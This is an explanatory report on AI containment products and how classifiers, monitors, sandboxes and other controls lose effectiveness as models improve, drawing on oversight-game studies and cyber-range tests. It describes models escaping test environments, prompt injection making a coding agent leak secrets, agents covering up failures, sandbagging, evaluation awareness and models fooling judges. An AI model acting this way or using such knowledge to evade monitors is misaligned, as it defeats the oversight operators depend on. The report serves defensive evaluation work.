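# Which AI Containment Products Lose Effectiveness as Models Become More Capable

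## What AI containment products are and what they must hold against

An AI containment product is a tool or service that limits what an AI system can do, reach or take, or that detects when the system oversteps. Most buyers want one because of agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run code, open files and call other services, often for hours with nobody watching. Developers train their models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but training only shapes what a model tends to do. Containment is meant to keep the damage small if that training has failed. The contained model is the one whose actions the product limits or monitors.

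Several vendors entered this market in autumn 2026. Nvidia launched a platform in September that pairs OpenShell, software controlling what an agent can access, with Sentry, a watchdog on separate hardware. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Nvidia cited reports of agents escaping their test environments as one reason for building the platform. Amazon's cloud division and the security firm Sysdig had products out by early November.

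### One coding agent and seven kinds of product

A hypothetical but ordinary example illustrates all seven categories. A software firm runs a coding agent that reads the firm's code, writes changes and tests them. The agent has to install outside software packages, so it can reach a package server, a machine on the firm's network that stores copies of public code libraries and fetches new ones from the internet. Some tests also use a secret key, a string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to the firm's cloud account. The package server is based on a real case, in which OpenAI ran one for models whose internet access it had switched off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under evaluation had got online through a previously unknown flaw in the server.

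A trusted-model classifier is a second model that scores the first model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks those that score badly. Its operators trust it not to work against them, usually because it is the weaker of the two models. At the software firm, it reads each change the agent proposes and blocks those that look malicious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives as examples Google's ShieldGemma (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama Guard 4 (12 billion). The Forum notes that smaller classifiers cost less to run but may be less accurate. Model developers put classifiers around their own services, and companies that build on those services often add more.

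Behavioural monitors examine a longer stretch of activity, including the agent's actions, its logs and sometimes the reasoning it writes before acting. If the coding agent opens the file with the secret key while working on page layout, the monitor should raise an alarm. Corporate security teams are the main customers. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) describes Sysdig's product, which records events in the core of the operating system and in the agent's own software, and can allow an action, hold it for a person to approve, or block it.

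A software sandbox runs the agent's code apart from the firm's real machines. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the term its usual meaning in systems security, which is something that restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources. Sandboxes differ a good deal in strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers containers, which are light and quick to start, and, for high-risk tests, a full virtual machine (VM), which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research use the toolkit. Startups tend to rent sandboxes instead, from hosts such as E2B. Amazon's open-source sandbox, described in *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026), checks what an agent has already done before letting it run the next command.

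Network isolation limits what a system can connect to. The coding agent, for example, might be allowed to connect only to the package server, which would then be the only route for egress, the traffic leaving the protected environment. Ordinary firms buy network isolation as firewalls and gateways, often bundled with the sandbox. The extreme version is an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) prescribes an air gap for the most sensitive systems of the leading AI labs. It also prescribes a physical cap on outbound bandwidth around the machines that hold a model's weights, the very large set of learned numbers that makes up the model. The cap should prevent a thief from copying the weights out over the network even if other defences fail.

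Hardware attestation verifies the machine that the software runs on. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. *KNOX* (2026) explains that a TEE can produce a report containing a signed measurement of the code it has loaded and the state it started in. The software firm's key store could check that report and refuse the secret key to any machine running altered software. Cloud customers with sensitive data and labs with model weights to protect buy hardware attestation.

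Cryptographic access controls make an action impossible without the right key. They include encrypted weights, signed code, and approvals that need two people's credentials. In the most useful form for the coding agent, the agent never holds the secret key. It sends a request, and a gateway outside the sandbox adds the key before forwarding the request. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* lists such a feature in OpenShell. Nearly every firm with a cloud account already owns some version of these controls, even if it doesn't consider them AI containment.

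Compute limits cap how much processing power a model can use. For the coding agent, they would cap spending, requests per minute or hours of unattended work. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* includes rate and spend limits in its recommended settings for agents that use approved services. A limit that would still bind a stolen model has to be built into the chips or the data centre, and governments and cloud providers are more likely to buy that than software firms are. As products, compute limits are the least mature of the seven.

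### Three attackers

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what access they start with and what they want. Vendors do not always supply one, which is a problem because a product that stops one attacker can be useless against another.

The first attacker is the contained model, acting beyond its instructions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses "misalignment" only for cases where the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Containment has to cover more than that, because a coding agent that looks for another route around a blocked download may only be trying to finish its job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and stopping forbidden actions whether they come from manipulation, error or a bad objective.

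A sandbox can work as designed and still not stop a user from misusing the model. Suppose an employee asks the coding agent to write attack software. The agent writes it inside the sandbox without affecting anything outside, and the employee copies the text off the screen. A classifier that checks requests and answers at least has a chance of catching this.

Containment products must also hold against theft by outsiders or staff. A thief at the software firm would want the secret key and the code, while a thief at a model developer would want the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that whoever obtains the weights can strip the safeguards and distribute an unconstrained copy. The developer's classifiers run on its own servers, so a stolen copy runs without them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that the company's chief executive wrote with the research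 institute RAND. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the top of that range, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They also count a model that tries to copy itself out as "a distinct form of insider threat". Much of what stops a state should also help against such a model, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

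The three attackers can merge. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page or document, an agent reads it and treats it as an instruction, and the outsider then acts with whatever access the agent has. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, because a language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven real attacks, including one in which text hidden in a code file caused Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to leak secrets from a developer's machine. A doctored package could do the same at the software firm.

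The table shows roughly where each category is useful in the coding-agent case. It covers what each product is for, but not how well it works.

| Category | Model acting beyond its instructions | User misusing the model | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-model classifier | Flags suspicious code it can understand | Main purpose | No effect on a stolen copy |
| Behavioural monitor | Main purpose | Can catch patterns across a session | Can reveal odd access to keys or weights |
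| Software sandbox | Main purpose | Little: the answer leaves with the user | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach |
| Network isolation | Main purpose | Little | Blocks or slows copying over the network |
| Hardware attestation | Confirms that the intended controls have loaded | Little | Main purpose |
| Cryptographic access controls | Keep the secret key out of the model's hands | Restrict who can log in | Main purpose |
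| Limits on computing power | Cap the size of a runaway job | Cap volume | Matter only if built into the thief's own chips |

### Learned controls and fixed controls

The categories also differ in how they reach a decision. Classifiers and most monitors are learned controls, which use a model to judge behaviour. The other five categories are fixed controls, which block an action no matter who attempts it. If the coding agent tries to send the secret key to an unfamiliar address, a learned control estimates how much the message resembles a leak, while a firewall drops the connection because the address is not on its list of allowed addresses. Security writers often call the two kinds probabilistic and deterministic.

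Fixed controls are too blunt to use alone, though buying only those would be simpler. A coding agent with no network access and no key is quite safe but not very useful. Once the firm lets the agent reach the package server, the rule that allows the connection allows both good and bad requests, and telling them apart takes judgement. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* says that robust security should not rest on detection alone, and that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness.

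A fixed guarantee can still fail. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the guarantee depends on the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the rest to be safe. For an agent, this includes the host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the mechanism that enforces the policy. A flaw in any of them can void the guarantee, including a mistake in a policy that the software enforces correctly.

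Many products combine deterministic and probabilistic controls. Nvidia's platform, for example, has a sandbox, access rules that a logic-based prover can check, and a monitor that inspects the agent's reasoning. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a less obvious mixture, in which a guardrail is meant to be deterministic but remains probabilistic because it relies on a language model to write or run its rules. A buyer therefore needs to know who or what wrote the rules, as well as what enforces them.

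How a product combines its parts also matters. One of Nvidia's design rules is that risk signals, such as a monitor's suspicion score, may tighten an agent's access but must never widen it. If the agent fools the monitor, the firm then loses some extra protection, but the underlying access rule still applies. If the monitor's approval can widen access, the whole product is only as reliable as that learned monitor.

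### The common view and what would refute it

The common view is that learned controls weaken as the contained model becomes more capable relative to its checker, and that fixed controls weaken more slowly. There is a good argument for this view. A learned control depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between the contained model and the model or person checking it, and Shah and colleagues expect oversight to get harder as that gap widens. For example, last year's classifier may not understand code that this year's model writes. A firewall doesn't need to understand the code, and its list of permitted addresses stays the same however capable the agent is.

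Official advice leans the same way. David C recommends that designers focus more on safeguards that don't use a language model, and warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Sellers of fixed controls agree. In IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?*, an Nvidia product director describes OpenShell as a way to "draw a deterministic line" that leaves the agent no choice. That is a fair description of what Nvidia sells, but it isn't evidence that agents can't get past it.

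Fixed controls may also weaken as models become more capable, because most consist partly of software and a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in it. The flaws that matter most are zero-days, which are unknown to the people who could fix them. If models get better at finding zero-days fast enough, a sandbox could lose its value sooner than a classifier. *Airlock* (2026) cites known vulnerabilities in gVisor, a widely used sandbox, and proposes moving the agent's supervisor into a separate hardware-protected VM, so that rules and logs survive even if the agent compromises both its sandbox and the operating system beneath.

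The other objection is that the checker can improve too. Shah and colleagues single out monitoring as a defence that stands to benefit from better AI, since an operator can upgrade the monitor whenever the contained model improves. The gap between the two might then stay small. But the checker has to be trusted, and the stronger it is, the harder it is to be confident that it is not itself working against its operators.

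The common view is that monitors lose effectiveness faster than sandboxes as models become more capable. Tests of increasingly capable models against the same sandbox and the same monitor would refute this view if escapes rose as steeply as missed detections, provided the threat model stayed the same and both controls got equal upkeep. It would also be refuted if upgrades kept a monitor's catch rate steady over several generations of models, while sandboxes needed rebuilding each time. One spectacular escape would not refute it, nor would one monitor that happened to catch everything, because the view is about how much a control's chance of failure rises for a given rise in model capability.

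A third result, in which encryption held but sandboxes failed, would weaken the view without quite reversing it. Both are fixed controls, but encryption relies mainly on mathematics and sandboxes rely on a great deal of code. In that case, the distinction between learned and fixed controls would be the wrong one for buyers to use.

A lack of incidents is poor evidence of whether a containment product works. The product may have a clean record because no capable model has ever tried to get past it. Singh and colleagues argue that a bounded test supports only claims about the conditions it covered. The software firm can therefore learn very little about its own sandbox from a trial in which another sandbox held last year's model with no package server.

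## How to measure a product's decline as models improve

To learn how long its sandbox will stay effective, the software firm has to test it, with the package server connected, against several increasingly capable models. The same procedure works for all seven categories. The firm writes down what the product should prevent, lists what that protection depends on, tests the product against successive models, and then calculates how often it fails now and, separately, how fast that failure rate is rising.

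### Writing the claim and listing what it depends on

The claim "the sandbox contains the agent" is too vague for any test to refute. A testable version would be "Told to reach the open internet, and given $500 of computing per run, the agent fails in at least 99 runs out of 100." This version specifies the attacker, the goal, the budget and what counts as a containment failure. It should also specify the setting, which can change the result. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt got through 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

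The failure rate also depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Both are valid failure rates, but if one success is enough to leak the secret key, the firm should use the per-scenario rate.

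The next step is to list the conditions that must stay true for the claim to hold. Most products depend on more than one.

| Dependency | In the coding-agent case | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's skill | The classifier understands the agent's code | An agent that writes code the classifier can't follow |
| No findable flaws | The agent can't find a hole in the sandbox or package server | Better or cheaper flaw-finding |
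| A hard mathematical problem | Nobody can forge the signature on approved code | New mathematics or a new kind of computer |
| Physical access | Nobody can tamper with the machine that holds the keys | A thief or insider in the building |
| People's conduct | Staff write sensible rules, install fixes and read alarms | Haste, mistakes or persuasion |

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to measure the checker's skill separately from the rest. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour obeys a given rule. A checker that judges code by what the code will do must therefore make some mistakes. A gateway that only checks whether a request is on the permitted list avoids this problem. The theorem doesn't predict how often a checker will err on the code that agents actually write. McCann also works for a vendor.

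Even careful people forget dependencies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network for hacking tests, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the router's configuration still gave the tested models a better starting position than AISI intended.

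### Testing successive models

The tester should change only the contained model and keep the product, task and budget the same. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* is a good template because it compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated networks. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute each model could use, and AISI saw no plateau. If the tester gives a newer model a bigger budget, the results will therefore partly reflect the bigger budget.

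The tester also has to tell the model to try to escape. Otherwise the failure rate reflects both the model's ability and its willingness, which can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. A firm that counted only spontaneous escapes would have wrongly concluded that its unchanged sandbox was getting better.

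Running each test with the product on and off helps for a similar reason. Anthropic's coding test included probes, which inspect incoming text for planted instructions. The probes cut successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% on Claude Opus 4.8, and from 0.56% to 0.18% on Opus 5. They removed roughly 70% of the successes on both, so most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came from the models themselves. On Claude Mythos 5 the probes barely helped (0.45% to 0.41%), though with so few successes this result could be noise.

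Results from two models are not enough to establish a trend. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly in one release and mostly disappeared in the next minor update, and it warns operators not to apply an old assessment to a new version.

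Even a long series needs careful reading, because successive models differ in more than capability. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that the smallest model tested did damage on 7 of 20 tasks, while the four most capable did damage on 1 each. It does not attribute the difference to capability, because the models also came from different families with different training. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, scores on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. How much effort developers had put into safeguards seemed to matter more.

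### The present failure rate and the rate of decline

A strong control may lose effectiveness with each new model until it is worse than a weak but stable one. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of bad actions by each of three successive models, while a sandbox fails in 0.1%, 0.4% and then 1.6% of runs. The sandbox is much the better control today. But if its failure rate keeps quadrupling while the monitor's miss rate stays at 10%, the sandbox will fail in 6.4% of runs with the next model and almost 26% with the one after that.

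The rate of decline measures how much effectiveness a product loses for a given rise in capability. Predicting when that loss will happen also requires an estimate of how fast models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models beat both trends. A sandbox that should hold until models can complete tasks eight times as long as today's, or three doublings, would last 24 months on the older estimate and about 14 on the newer one. The later section on sandboxes calculates such lifetimes more carefully, and the one on classifiers uses Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, to relate the capability gap to the chance of failure.

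### Small gaps and many attempts

If a control stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it stops n in a row is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the control would have to stop 99.99% of them.

By the same arithmetic, a clean record is limited evidence that a sandbox works. If the firm's sandbox holds in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be 3%, because a sandbox with that failure rate would hold in all 100 about one time in twenty.

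*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that the formula may not fit when attackers adapt or targets differ in difficulty. Unequal difficulty makes the formula overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. At a success rate of 0.56% per attempt, 200 independent attempts at each of Anthropic's 40 scenarios should have broken about 27 of them, but the attacker broke 13. Its successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios, and it rarely succeeded in others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same effect in another benchmark, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

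*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better formula for this situation. It assumes that each harmful request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is roughly 1 − C × N^(−α), where C is a constant and α is small when many requests almost never succeed. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the result of 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

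The formula gives a rough forecast when applied to the Opus 4.5 figures. The share of attacks still failing fell from 66.4% at 10 attempts to 37% at 100, a factor of 0.56. At 1,000 attempts it should fall to about 21%, meaning attackers would succeed about 79% of the time. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method can do worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so product comparisons should use the number of attempts the products will really face.

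The simple formula treats attempts as independent, so it understates the risk from an attacker that adapts. An agent that learns from each failure has a better chance next time, and once it has found a hole in the sandbox, it can use that hole on every later run. The defender can adapt too, for example by locking the agent out after its third suspicious request. Layered controls aren't necessarily independent either, since one weakness may defeat several of them.

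### Three patterns of decline

Some controls decline gradually because the capability gap widens. AISI saw signs of this when it tried to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. With small models, monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning became less accurate as the tasks got harder, possibly because models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks and the monitors couldn't always distinguish these from sandbagging.

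Other controls decline because attacks get cheaper. The chance of success per attempt may stay the same, but the same money buys more attempts. The Decoder reports that individual cyber tasks both models could solve reliably cost AISI about $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents each with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. At those prices, $1,000 buys 80 attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Against a control that fails once in 1,000 independent attempts, that raises the attacker's chance of success from 8% to 97%. A newer model may also need less work per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that successful attacks cost substantially less with that model than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even assuming the same price per unit of text.

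Defenders can make attacks harder again, which is a good reason to record how much effort they take. In AISI's trends report, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given both the same result.

Decline is hardest to measure when a control shows none until a discovery breaks it outright. A sandbox with one undiscovered flaw has a perfect record until an agent finds that flaw. OpenAI's Astra, for example, found and used two unreported flaws during a benchmark of known ones.

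The Zero Energy test is the closest thing on record to a sudden break. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so a real company might have fared better. Even so, a plot of models' success rates would have stayed at zero through GPT-5.6 Sol. For controls like this, it is more useful to track how often models find flaws in similar software, how far they get before failing, and how quickly suppliers issue fixes.

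A buyer can often tell the patterns apart by changing one thing at a time. If a better checker lowers the failure rate, the capability gap was the problem. If a bigger attack budget raises it, the attackers were limited by their budget. If the rate stays at zero after both changes, the control may be sound or may have an undiscovered flaw.

### What spoils the tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. The trend is weaker among open models, where *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that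 a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, and that training a model to follow instructions often added more.

A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test. This problem affects tests of behavioural monitors most, since a model that behaves well during the test gives the monitor nothing to detect. It affects a sandbox test less if the tester orders the model to attack, although the model could still hold back.

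Weak testers are probably a more common problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a guard model that blocked 96% of attacks, which left too few failures to show whether it shared weaknesses with other safeguards. A high score may only mean that the attacker was weak. Anthropic's coding attacker, for instance, had a low success rate against Opus 5 partly because it had practised on earlier models. Better tools can also strengthen a tester. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model and raised its success on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

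The tester should therefore use the strongest model available, with good tools and its safeguards off. AISI did most of this with Zero Energy and still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports. Today's strongest model is a reasonable stand-in for the one a future thief would use, since open models are about seven months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's simulated networks, according to The Decoder.

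Benchmarks also become less useful once models score at or near the maximum. Anthropic retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored that high for several releases. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training and built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, so a tester should run both the old and new versions on at least one model. Measuring time and cost can keep a test useful for a while after scores reach the maximum. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time they finished a run, but the median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

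## Trusted-model classifiers and the capability gap

When the coding agent finishes a change, the trusted-model classifier receives the code, a description of the task and a question such as "Does this code do anything the task doesn't call for?" A language model picks its next word by scoring every possible word, so the classifier doesn't need to write out an answer. The firm's software can compare its scores for "Yes" and "No" and convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, had models judge answers to school maths problems this way, then calibrated the numbers on samples with known answers. Without calibration, a score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% chance that the correct answer is "Yes".

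### Thresholds and false alarms

The firm then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software blocks a change. A lower threshold catches more malicious changes but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes a week and one of them is malicious. A threshold that catches 90% of malicious changes and blocks 2% of harmless ones produces about 20 false alarms. If catching 99% means blocking 15% of harmless changes, the firm gets about 150 false alarms, and whoever reviews them will probably start approving them without checking carefully.

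A vendor can therefore advertise a higher catch rate without improving the classifier. Buyers should ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and track both as models improve. A classifier is getting worse if it catches 95% of attacks from each of three successive models but blocks twice as much harmless work each time.

A better classifier makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. When Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 16% of a small model's wrong answers, while a judge with 1.5 billion accepted 45%.

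### Why a weaker checker misses things

Four of Wang's judges also scored answers from two models, the stronger one three times the size of the other, and all four accepted a higher share of the stronger model's wrong answers. The share rose from 16% to 22% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 45% to 56% for the smallest. This is probably because a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. The best of these judges accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

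AISI points out that a user and a capable model could also converse in a form that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng et al., 2026) measured the effect across a wider range of model sizes. Four models from one family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges. The judges had to tell honest records of work from records in which the agent had covered up a failure, for example by inventing a file. Their accuracy was 78–85% when the agent was the smallest model and 62–71% when it was the largest; guessing would score 50%.

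That is good evidence for decline, but it comes from one kind of task. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge on two other benchmarks, which tested unsafe behaviour and broken instructions, and its accuracy didn't fall steadily as agents got stronger. On one of them, it was most accurate when judging Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the most capable agents in the test. The correct labels also came from a vote of three leading models, so a mistake those models shared would have been labelled correct.

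### Oversight as a rated game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to express the capability gap as a number. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Models played both roles against one another, and each model received one Elo rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as an opponent, E_H. The overseer's chance of winning is then

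p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the overseer is 200 points behind, the exponent is 0.5. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, its chance of winning is 1/4.16, or about 24%. At 400 points behind, its chance is 1/11, or about 9%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against it by ten.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than a model's general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They described how game rating changes with general ability using a line in three pieces. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and its game rating stays flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its game rating rises by α points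 for each point of general ability. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as possible, as it could in a simple game like noughts and crosses, so its rating is flat again.

The slope α largely determines how fast oversight declines. Suppose an overseer and its opponent are evenly matched, and a new release raises the opponent's general ability by 100 points. If the opponent's slope is 1, its game rating also rises by 100 and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%. If the slope is 0.2, the chance falls only to 47%. Once the opponent's general ability has passed g₂, further releases don't change the overseer's chance.

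Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. They also calculated the chance that "nested" oversight succeeds. In this setup, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. The last column gives the overall chance for a final model 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, using the number of steps that worked best.

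| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Nested success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a secret enemy among them | Both sides gain, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | The judge gains, the debaters barely | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault planted in a program | The opponent gains steeply, the reviewer barely | 10.0% |
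| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping | The monitor gains, the AI barely | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the rest, but it is close to useless because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. Wargames has the lowest success rate even though the escaping AI gained little from being smarter, presumably because the monitors started well behind. A low success rate is therefore a separate problem from one that falls steeply as models improve, as it was for the sandbox and monitor in the previous section's example.

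The slopes are evidence against the idea that oversight always gets worse as models improve. In Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the overseer and did almost nothing for its opponent. If both sides improved at the same pace, oversight would get better with each generation in those two games and in Mafia. It would get worse, as commonly expected, only in Backdoor Code.

Backdoor Code is also the game most like the software firm's problem. The opponent had to alter a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input, without the reviewer flagging it. Stronger models won more often because more of their planted faults worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. Such a firm would face more working attacks from a stronger agent, but its classifier would miss the same share of them.

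### How far the games can be trusted

The percentages in the table are projections. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points, so the figures for a gap of 400 depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won only about half of their games against the weakest reviewers, while the projection for a gap of 400 is that oversight succeeds just 10.0% of the time. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and today's agents are far more capable.

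The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The opponents misbehaved because their prompts told them to. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and a model that can write a good escape plan in a story may not be able to carry it out. The planted faults were in short programs and were often obvious to people, whereas a real attack may be spread over many files. Backdoor Code also has no penalty for false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every program would never lose. On one of the four sets of debate questions, neither judges nor debaters gained much from being more capable.

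A buyer can still use the method by running several agents against several classifiers on its own code, fitting the two slopes, and seeing whether the agents or the classifiers gain more from each new generation. That would be more informative than any of the published percentages.

### When capability isn't the problem

A classifier may do badly for reasons unrelated to its capability. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether nine models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, could spot data leaks. Each model saw a user ask a service for a personal detail and had to decide whether the reply contained another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked the type was right every time, while the nine models averaged 60.9%, only slightly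 better than guessing.

Xu found no link between a model's capability and the size of its shortfall, although a sample of nine models can reveal only a large effect. Accuracy did improve, without any model upgrades, when Xu added one sentence telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested with and without that sentence, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score.

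Some leaks are invisible to any checker that sees only one exchange. Xu expresses the limit as

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV.

Accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean exchanges passed. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaky and clean exchanges look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the leaked value could equally have been the customer's own, TV is 0 and even a perfect reasoner can only guess. Monitors need more information to do better. When Xu ran each request a second time with the other customer's data changed, and told the monitors what to compare, average accuracy reached 90.0%. Accuracy stayed at 50.4% when the monitors had to imagine the second run.

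The software firm could easily make the same mistake. A classifier may correctly detect that a piece of code sends data to a certain address but be unable to determine whether the firm owns that address. A more capable classifier would have the same problem, but a list of the firm's addresses would solve it.

Better instructions don't remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail and flagged 0.9% of clean exchanges, but caught only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of those other leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges.

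Xu varied the checker's ability but had no opponent trying to hide anything, so the results don't show that a widening capability gap is harmless. They do show that a poor classifier score is weak evidence of such a gap. Before concluding that an agent has become too capable for its classifier, the firm should check what it told the classifier to look for.

### Upgrading the checker

Wang's main experiment somewhat supports the idea that the firm can keep up by upgrading its classifier along with its agent. Two small models were rewarded during training whenever a fixed judge accepted their answers. The judges varied in size. The models learned to get wrong answers accepted but did not clearly improve on new problems. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges accepted 76–99%. Within each family of judges, the models fooled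 the larger judge less often.

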